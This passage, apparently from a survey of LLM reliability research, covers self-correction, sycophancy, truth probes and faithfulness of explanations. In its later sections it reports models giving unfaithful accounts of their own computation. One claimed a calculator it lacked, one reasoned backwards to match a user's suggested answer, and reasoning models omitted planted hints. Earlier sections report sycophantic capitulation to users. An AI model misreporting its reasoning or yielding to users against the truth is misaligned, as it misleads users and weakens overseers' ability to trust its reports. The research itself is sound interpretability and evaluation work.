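The difference helps to explain a long dispute over self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school word problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

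Earlier papers had reported improvements, but Huang and colleagues found that some of them used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the word problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because the model could not change an answer that was already right. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the pessimistic view, as its title shows.

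Those models are now old, but the arithmetic behind their losses still applies. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives it as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

where A is the accuracy before revision, R is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision therefore helps only when A is below R/(R + H).

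On yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by about one percentage point, because it started at 89.3%, and those rates lower accuracy when it starts above about 86.5%. A model with the same rates and a starting accuracy of 60% would have gained almost 11 points.

Zhang tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 tested on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on school word problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. A separate test compared five instructions for revising the yes-or-no answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while those that pushed the model harder to change its answer made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

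Stronger models make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models repaired a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did.

Self-correction works much better when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models SAT problems, and a second pass removed about two-thirds of their errors on average. It turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems, compared with up to 13.25% on two benchmarks of difficult reasoning and expert knowledge. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh attempt, so part of the gain may come from the extra try. But the models spoiled few right answers, as one would expect if they were checking the conditions.

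### Training models to check themselves

Developers can also train a model to revise well. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) began with a Gemini model whose accuracy on competition mathematics dropped from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. They first trained models to imitate examples of successful corrections, but the models mostly learned to keep their first answer.

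Reinforcement learning worked better. The first stage rewarded good second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. This made it harder for the model to earn its reward by getting the first answer right and then changing nothing. The second stage rewarded both answers and added a bonus when the second improved on the first. Before training, second answers scored 11.2 points lower than first answers. After training, they scored about 4.4 points higher, an improvement of 15.6 points.

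The rewards came from comparing the model's answers with stored correct ones. The finished model can revise without outside feedback only because it received that feedback during training. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several such methods and also attributes their success to feedback on outcomes. Newer methods work on smaller parts of an answer. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained to check and repair individual steps corrected themselves more often and more effectively.

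Training can also reward a model for admitting errors it doesn't fix. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their model tended to declare its own mathematical proofs correct even when a separately trained checker easily found flaws. They then based about a quarter of the reward on how accurately the model assessed its own proof. After this training, the proofs the model rated highest scored well above its average proof, according to the researchers' own checker.

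By 2026 researchers had shown that models can learn to correct their reasoning, mainly on tasks where reference answers or a trained checker were available during training, so the word "yet" in the 2023 title was apt. Learning to correct reasoning does not give a model facts that its weights do not contain.

### Agreement between several answers

Comparing a model's answers to the same question can still reveal guesses, as the two-answer check on SimpleQA did. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, compares each sentence of an answer with the model's other answers to that question and flags any sentence those answers don't support.

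Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely the meanings of the answers are spread. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, so "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as one. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the entropy is

−Σ p ln p

added up over the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0. If five answers give one date, three give another and two give a third, the entropy is about 1.03. Ten different dates give 2.30, the highest value possible with ten answers.

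Agreement can also improve answers. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the school word problems with one attempt and 88.2% when a program took the most common of nine answers. A debate between copies of the model, which also used nine responses, reached 83.0%. Voting works here because correct solutions all lead to the same answer, while arithmetic slips usually lead to different wrong ones.

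If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model answered Canberra every time, and majority voting picks Sydney. Similarly, repeated sampling would not have revealed that the models with updated facts also accepted the old answer, because they consistently gave the new one to an open question.

When no reference answers exist, some developers now train models to agree with the majority of their own answers. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), this works surprisingly well, but training on true answers still gives better final results. Rewarding agreement presumably also makes agreement a weaker sign of correctness afterwards, since the model has learned to repeat its most common answer whether or not it is right.

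People can also ask a model how confident it is. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models could partly predict whether their own answers would be right. But a model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates any other text, and *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports that six frontier models were still miscalibrated in 2026.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

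Verdicts can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) asked eight models whether the writers of 200 hotel reviews, half truthful and half deceptive, were lying. Each model judged every review with three versions of the question, for a total of 4,800 judgments.

Barkett and colleagues measured truth-bias, the share of reviews that a model judged truthful. An unbiased judge would score near 50% on this set, but GPT-4.1 averaged 91%. It accepted 98% of the truthful reviews and caught only 16% of the deceptive ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 66.5% of the reviews truthful when the question was neutral, and 29% of the same reviews when the question first mentioned that the text might be deceptive.

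On average, the reasoning models had a lower truth-bias (59%) than comparable models without reasoning (71%). But the comparison includes only three pairs, and in the DeepSeek pair the reasoning model had the higher truth-bias (79% against 55%). All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Barkett and colleagues interpret the high acceptance rates as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Their experiment can't establish this, because the user never expressed an opinion about any review. It is also unclear whether the reviews contain enough evidence to judge them. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) questions whether text alone reveals lies, and reports that larger models were not notably better at detecting them.

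Newer results also suggest that prompts change how often a model calls something a lie more than how well it tells lies from truth. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) prompted models to apply different psychological theories of lying. Depending on the theory, the models judged between 32% and 88% of the messages truthful, but their accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%.

### When the user pushes back

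Researchers have to vary what the user says to measure sycophancy itself. University of Arizona News reported in September 2026 that a team at the university did this in long conversations with seven models. When false statements recurred in the conversation, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to endorse them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, a pattern the team calls "reverberation".

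All seven models were easier to mislead on obscure topics. The Arizona team suggests that more training data on a topic makes a model harder to mislead. This fits the results with invented facts, but the team could not see what the commercial models had been trained on. The persuadability result is less clear. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers could not reliably interpret. Four of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, corrected every error when given a second chance.

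The seven models are old by now, but newer ones also change their answers when a user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They took a conversation in which the model had already answered, added one line of objection from the user and asked for the answer again. They also asked again without the objection, because a model sometimes changes its answer anyway. The difference in how often the answer changed shows the effect of the objection.

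On 240 short moral dilemmas, the models that changed their verdicts most when the user stated the opposite opinion differed from those that did so most when the user only disputed the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opposite opinion, but only 4.0 points more often after a mild challenge. Claude Opus 5's rate barely changed in either case.

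How consistently a model answered a dilemma only partly predicted whether it would keep its answer after an objection. Objections had much more effect where the model's own answers were split. But even where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21, it changed its answer 17.5 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion in a single sentence than when the user raised no objection.

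It is unclear how far reasoning protects models against sycophancy. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that reasoning generally made final answers less sycophantic, although models sometimes justified giving way with faulty logic or calculations. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models drifted under pressure as much as others did, and that giving way lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on average. Reasoning doesn't remove the problem, since GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting still behaved sycophantically on 36% of the invented, self-contradictory mathematics problems in *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*.

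A model may be right to change its answer, since the user may have spotted a real mistake. The moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so they can't show whether a change is a correction or a failure. Huang and Zhang therefore also used arithmetic problems. After an objection, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new calculation. This difference would not show up in a count of changed answers.

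## The search for a truth signal inside the model

A model that changes its verdict when a user objects may have no settled view behind the verdict. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, claimed more generally that ChatGPT is indifferent to whether anything it writes is true. They called its output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters, who pay no attention to the truth, from liars, who keep track of it in order to hide it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who announces that the people make the town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

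Bullshit in this sense can be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as writing that the bullshitter necessarily misrepresents "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore apply the word to ChatGPT's correct answers as well as its false ones.

They argue that ChatGPT does not aim at truth, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it cannot intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its developers designed it to continue text convincingly. Such a program will often write true sentences, but it writes them because they are likely continuations. The training formula in the first section supports this, since it contains no term for truth.

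The three philosophers call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They suggest, more tentatively, that ChatGPT produces this too, because its function is to pass for an ordinary conversational partner. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that misperceives the world and needs better sources, a remedy they thought had failed. Web search has since cut Claude Opus 4.5's error rate on *HalluHard* by about half, which undermines that objection. But a bluffer with an encyclopaedia would also make fewer errors, so the improvement doesn't refute their main thesis.

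### Can a program be indifferent?

Fisher thinks the comparison of language models to bullshitters is broadly right but objects to the details. Indifference may be a state of mind, which a mindless program cannot have. Even if indifference is only a lack of concern, a bullshitter has to say something, and saying something normally requires an intention, which is why wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees isn't telling anyone to be quiet.

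In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher defines bullshitting by a model's procedure rather than its attitude. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". Plain next-token generation fits this definition, but checking an answer against documents or passing a calculation to other software does not, even if the documents are poor and the answer is wrong.

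Fisher's example is a prompt asking ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. In October 2023, ChatGPT described a misstep at a garden party in the summer of 1992, with a crowd of photographers present. A month later, it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, though she left the cause open. The two replies can't show whether it had, because post-training can teach a model to decline such questions without checking anything.

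Wyatt's *Output first* proposes judging models by the quality of what they write and ignoring their attitudes. By that standard, a model would bullshit only some of the time. Routledge's *Has the world gone botshit crazy* (2025) holds that Fisher and other critics have not fully answered the argument that ChatGPT is a bullshitter on its own terms. Routledge objects that the argument has implausible implications and that the label has been counterproductive in education.

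Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, respond to the argument that a model trained only to predict text cannot really know anything. They think this argument confuses a system's goal with the way the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans keep track of many truths because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Keeping track of which cities are in which states might likewise help a model continue "New Orleans is in", but whether a model keeps track of such facts is an empirical question.

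*Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth, and compares scores before and after training on people's ratings. But indifference is hard to measure without some sign of what the model treats as true, which researchers have looked for in the model's internal activity.

### How a probe works

A model converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using information from the tokens before it. A layer's output vectors are its activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a statement is true.

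1. Researchers collect statements with known labels, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" (true) and "The city of Riga is in Estonia" (false).
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token.
3. They fit a linear classifier, which gives each statement a score.
4. They test the classifier on statements it has not seen, first on the same topic and then on new ones.

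The score is

g(h) = h·θ + β = h₁θ₁ + h₂θ₂ + … + h_dθ_d + β

where h is the vector of d activations, θ is the "truth direction" and β is a constant. Fitting means choosing θ and β so that true statements score above zero and false ones below. Suppose there were only two activations, and fitting gave θ = (2, −1) and β = −1. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) would score 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe would call it true. One with activations (0.5, 1) would score −1, so the probe would call it false.

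The simplest way to choose θ is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones, which gives the mean-difference probe.

Real models have thousands of activations per token, which gives a probe many ways to separate two lists of sentences. The probe may pick up a difference that has nothing to do with truth, so success on new topics is much better evidence that it detects truth than success on the original topic.

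### Early probes and why they failed

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, or probe, to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still no lie detector for language models* tested the method on negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", which the original data lacked. On a set of common facts, negating the statements reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The probes failed even when their training included other negated sentences.

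Burns and colleagues had introduced contrast-consistent search in 2022, a method that needs no labels. It pairs each statement with its negation and trains a probe to give the two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that make this quantity small:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

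This tests coherence, and properties other than truth can also pass. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the property "most Westerners believe this" would also be high for one sentence in most pairs and low for the other. Russell's invented past would pass for the same reason. In experiments, the method was also unreliable on sentences with negations.

In "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark found that a mean-difference probe could separate many true statements from false ones. Changing the model's activations along the probe's direction also changed the model's answers about whether a statement was true. However, the best direction for statements such as "Riga is in Latvia" seemed to differ from the best one for negations such as "Riga is not in Latvia". One hypothesis they considered was that models represent the truth of several types of statement without having a single feature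 for truth.

Probes sometimes do better than a model's own answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) found that in many cases this was because the probes were better calibrated on uncertain answers, rather than because the models were lying, as some researchers had concluded. The probes did not get more answers right with high confidence.

### True, false or neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trace the failures of earlier probes to three assumptions.

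The first is that truth and falsity are opposite ends of one line. This forces every statement towards one end or the other, including statements about which the model has learned nothing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write K for what a model absorbed in training and P(φ | K) for the support K gives to a statement φ. They then define three cases:

- φ is true to the model if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold ζ.
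- φ is false to the model if P(not φ | K) reaches a threshold ξ.
- φ is neither if both fall short.

With both thresholds at 0.8, a statement and its negation that each have a support of 0.5 would count as neither.

The second assumption is that human labels match what the model has learned. A person with a map can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data. A probe trained on such labels may learn to reproduce the labelling instead of detecting what the model has learned. Its scores are also hard to interpret, since a score near the boundary could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is inaccurate.

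The third assumption is that the signal sits at the last token. In "Boston is in the US.", most earlier probes would read only the full stop. But the sentence becomes true or false at "US", and the model may not carry that information forward to the full stop. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied such probes to other tokens, the probes confidently classified "the", "city" and "of" as true or false before the sentence contained a claim.

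Their alternative, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), treats a sentence as a bag of tokens. The label applies to the whole bag, so the method has to find which tokens carry the signal. It builds a truth detector in three stages.

1. It fits a dividing plane on the assumption that each true statement contains at least one token with the signal, and that no other statement contains any.
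2. It relabels the tokens. A token counts as positive only if it scores near the top and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
3. It fits an ordinary linear classifier to the relabelled tokens.

The same procedure produces a detector for falsity and one for "neither". A further formula turns the three scores, after rescaling, into probabilities:

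p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

Scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and −1 for neither give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Conformal prediction then uses labelled examples to decide which labels remain plausible. The resulting set may contain only "true", both "true" and "neither", or no label at all. It should contain the correct label at least, say, 90% of the time for statements similar to the labelled examples.

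However, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train on human labels for real cities and drugs, and the "correct label" in the guarantee is also the one in the dataset. So the method only partly avoids their second objection.

### Invented cities and drugs

The experiments used 22,655 statements, about half of them negated. To get statements no model could have learned about, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names, much as the EPFL team did for Hoibalbali, but did not teach the models these names.

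| Topic | Source of real facts | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | GeoNames | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Uses of medicines | DrugBank | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | WordsAPI | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

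The researchers tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights each. They compared sAwMIL with three earlier types of probe, with a three-way probe that read only the last token, and with asking the model directly.

The earlier probes did moderately well on the last token but much worse on the whole sentence, and they transferred poorly to new topics. They often classified statements about invented cities and drugs as true or false with high confidence. In some settings they did worse than asking the model directly, even though models tended to overuse one answer when asked. The three-way last-token probe did about as well as sAwMIL on the topic it was trained on, but sAwMIL transferred better. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier probes, which were designed only to separate true from false.

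To test whether a direction affects what a model writes, the researchers cut a sentence off just before its answer, as in "The city of Riga is in". They pushed the last token's activations one way along the direction and then the other, and measured the change in log-probability for the right answer and for a random sequence of the same length. The effect is the difference between those two changes, in units of the leftover variation. It was 0.439 for sAwMIL, 0.411 for a 2024 probe by Bürger and colleagues, and 0.155 for the mean-difference probe.

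This shows that the directions do more than describe the activations. It is weaker evidence that they represent truth, because a direction that made country names in general more likely would also raise "Latvia" above the random sequence used for comparison. Comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia" would be a harder test.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsity are not opposites inside a model, because sAwMIL's truth and falsity directions do not point in opposite ways. The design of the detectors could produce this result on its own, since each detector has to separate its own group of statements from two others. Suppose that true statements have average activations of (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and those about invented things (0, −3), so that truth and falsity are exact opposites. If each detector takes the difference between its own group's average and the average of the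 other two groups, the truth direction is (1.5, 1.5) and the falsity direction is (−1.5, 1.5), which are at right angles.

The results suggest that statements about invented things form their own group, since they did not simply fall between true and false. But the third detector may respond partly to unfamiliar words, such as "Staakess" and "Marbate". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for what a model doesn't know. Testing real but obscure facts, or events after the end of training, would help to separate the effect of not knowing something from the effect of unfamiliar words. A related paper, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), measures how far a probe's boundary moves when the definition of truth changes.

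### When does a signal count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal signal belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

Accuracy means that the signal is mostly right on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to have learned it too. This is the easiest criterion to test, but other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online", also match truth on these questions. The questions where such properties differ from truth are often disputed ones, which nobody can label.

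A probe is coherent if its classifications are logically consistent. If it classifies "Paris is in France" as true, it should classify the negation as false, and it should classify "A is to the left of B" the same way as "B is to the right of A". Early probes failed this test on negations.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading truth from the model works across subjects. Results from 2026 are mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred well across definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements but failed almost entirely on sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A single probe trained on all the types together worked well, so the earlier probes had apparently missed a general direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer also weakened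 within a single subject when judging a statement took a few more steps.

Use means that the model relies on the signal to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. The steering experiments provide this kind of evidence, though mostly for much simpler tasks. It is hard to say in general how a belief should affect a model's output, because a true belief would help the model deceive people as well as inform them.

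In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and directions became consistent across subjects when the training data was diverse. The best results came from individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

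These results are evidence that something inside a model tracks truth. They also complicate Fisher's definition, since a model that uses such a signal may be assessing what it writes even without a search engine. They don't refute Hicks, Humphries and Slater, because a bullshitter may know the truth and ignore it. Refuting them would require showing that the signal usually determines what the model asserts, even when a user would prefer to hear something else.

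### What a probe could verify

A good probe would be most useful for checking whether a model's answer matches what the model has learned. If a model agrees with a user's false statement while the probe classifies it as false, the model may be deferring to the user rather than making an honest mistake. Checking this is harder than reading off simple facts, as the failure on sycophantic lies shows. One reason, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), is that a probe cannot distinguish the true answer from the answer the instructions call for if the two match in every training example. It can then fail on other examples, even though the truth is still recoverable from the activations.

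A probe's output doesn't establish whether the claim itself is true. In an EPFL model that had fully learned the invented claim about Hoibalbali, a perfect probe should classify that claim as true. It would also classify a widespread misconception from the training corpus as true. A probe that classified the misconception as false might be more helpful to a user, but that verdict would have to come from the probe's own training labels or from some other signal in the activations.

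Comparing a probe's reading with the model's answer is therefore not an independent check on the claim, since both depend on the same weights.

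## How a model explains an addition and how it carried it out

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, the model replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the standard school method, and it does give 95. But when the researchers traced the steps inside the model that led to its answer, they found a different method.

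A model's explanation of its answer is faithful if it matches how the model produced that answer. Every step in the account of carrying is correct, but the account was not faithful. Truth probes could not have revealed this, because they only estimate whether a model treats a statement as true. Tracing, by contrast, tries to follow the calculation from the question to the answer.

### Two paths to 95

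The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum by treating the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other handled only the last digits. It matched "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5", much as a person remembers that 6 + 9 is 15. The model then combined the two results to get 95.

Combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit works because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the one closest to the estimate of 92 is 95. Any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum would have given the same answer.

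Lindsey and colleagues repeated the trace on the longer conversation that included the question about method, and found that the model had reached 95 by the same steps. They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating training text in which people carry the 1, but it learned to add through the gradual adjustment of its weights, and nothing in that process required its explanations to match its method.

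### How the tracing works

A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore built a more readable substitute for part of the model and used it to study one prompt at a time.

1. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's activity using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as "ends in 9" or "Texas".
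2. They ran the prompt through this substitute. They added correction terms for whatever it failed to reproduce, and copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer. After removing weak connections and grouping similar features by hand, they had a diagram called an attribution graph.
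4. They went back to the original model, suppressed a group of features and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and suppressing features can show that it is wrong. For example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, the model appeared to work out "Texas" first, although there was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

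The two-path account of the addition passed a similar test, though not perfectly. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 made the model answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 made it answer 91, but the same reasoning would predict 92. So the account describes a real part of the calculation but leaves something out.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method doesn't show why the model attended to one part of the prompt and not another. It also can't rule out that something like carrying happened in a part of the model that the graph missed, but suppressing the features showed that the answer depended on steps missing from the model's explanation. The published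 examples are hand-picked successes from one lightweight 2024 model, so they can't show how often explanations go wrong in this way.

### What the account of carrying is worth

The model's reply contained two claims, that 36 + 59 is 95 and that the model found this by carrying. A reader can check the first claim by following the carrying steps, which amount to a small proof whether or not the model used them. The second claim is about what happened inside the model, and the correct sum does not support it.

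The difference matters more for predicting what the model will do next. Someone who believed the model's account of carrying might expect it to make a schoolchild's mistakes, such as forgetting the 1 and answering 85. The trace suggests that the model would instead get the last digit right but make an estimate that is too far off.

Some explanations do match the model's calculation. In another example, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, explaining that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased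 appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

In this case, the stated reason was at least part of the real one, but that would not have made the diagnosis correct. If a model misreads a patient's symptoms, a faithful explanation will accurately reflect the misreading, so a doctor still has to check the diagnosis against the patient.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

The model explained its addition only after giving the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can affect the answer because the model receives it as input. It might therefore seem a better guide to how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterward.

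Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the trace showed that it had used this step.

The other two examples required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't work out directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though they could not rule out a calculation their method had missed. They call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

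In the remaining example, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model divided the user's 4 by 5 and gave 0.8 as the start of its value for the cosine. Its written working then went forwards, multiplying the cosine by 5 to reach 4. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

The steps in this working fit together because the model chose one of them to make the total match the user's own answer. Their coherence is therefore not evidence that the answer is correct, and a user who took it as confirmation would be using their answer to support itself.

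The researchers also changed the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user gave. On the square root problem, the model sometimes hesitated but always reached 8.

### Counting how often models mention a hint

Anyone can test whether changing a hint changes a model's answer without access to the model's internal activity, so researchers can repeat the test over many questions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

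These percentages cover only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so they don't mean that three-quarters of all reasoning is unfaithful. They do show how little can be learned from a hint's absence from the reasoning. Suppose that a hint determines half of a model's answers, and that the model mentions it in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. Among the answers whose reasoning does not mention the hint, the share that the hint determined is

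0.375 / (0.375 + 0.5) ≈ 43%

Reading the reasoning and finding no hint has only lowered the probability from 50% to 43%. Finding a mention would be much more informative.

Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. The rates probably also depend on the kind of question. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down. On a problem too long to solve that way, the model has to use its written steps, so leaving out the ones that matter would be harder.

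### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A model can calculate an answer correctly but give a wrong explanation of how it did so. It can also misapply a concept that it has explained correctly. GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

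Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this pattern after Potemkin villages, the façades that supposedly hid the lack of real villages. Their argument starts from how exams work for people. A teacher can't ask a student about every possible haiku, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few, predictable ways. For instance, a student who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition and every example wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings.

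Mancoridis and colleagues write f for one way of interpreting a concept, which labels every possible example or definition valid or invalid, and f* for the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions, S, such that any person who answers all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

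A model could pass an exam written for people and still misunderstand the concept being tested, if it misunderstands it in a way that people don't. If models can do this, high scores on such exams are weaker evidence of understanding in models than in students.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models first defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The researchers counted errors only when the model had defined the concept correctly.

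The reported "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for classifying examples means the models were wrong on about 27.5% of these questions, not 55%. The rate is double the error rate, so that 1 means chance, because a coin toss would classify half the examples correctly. The table shows the error rate without the doubling, as the percentage of wrong answers after a correct definition.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
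|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

So a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use the concept. The models are all old now, and newer ones may do much better.

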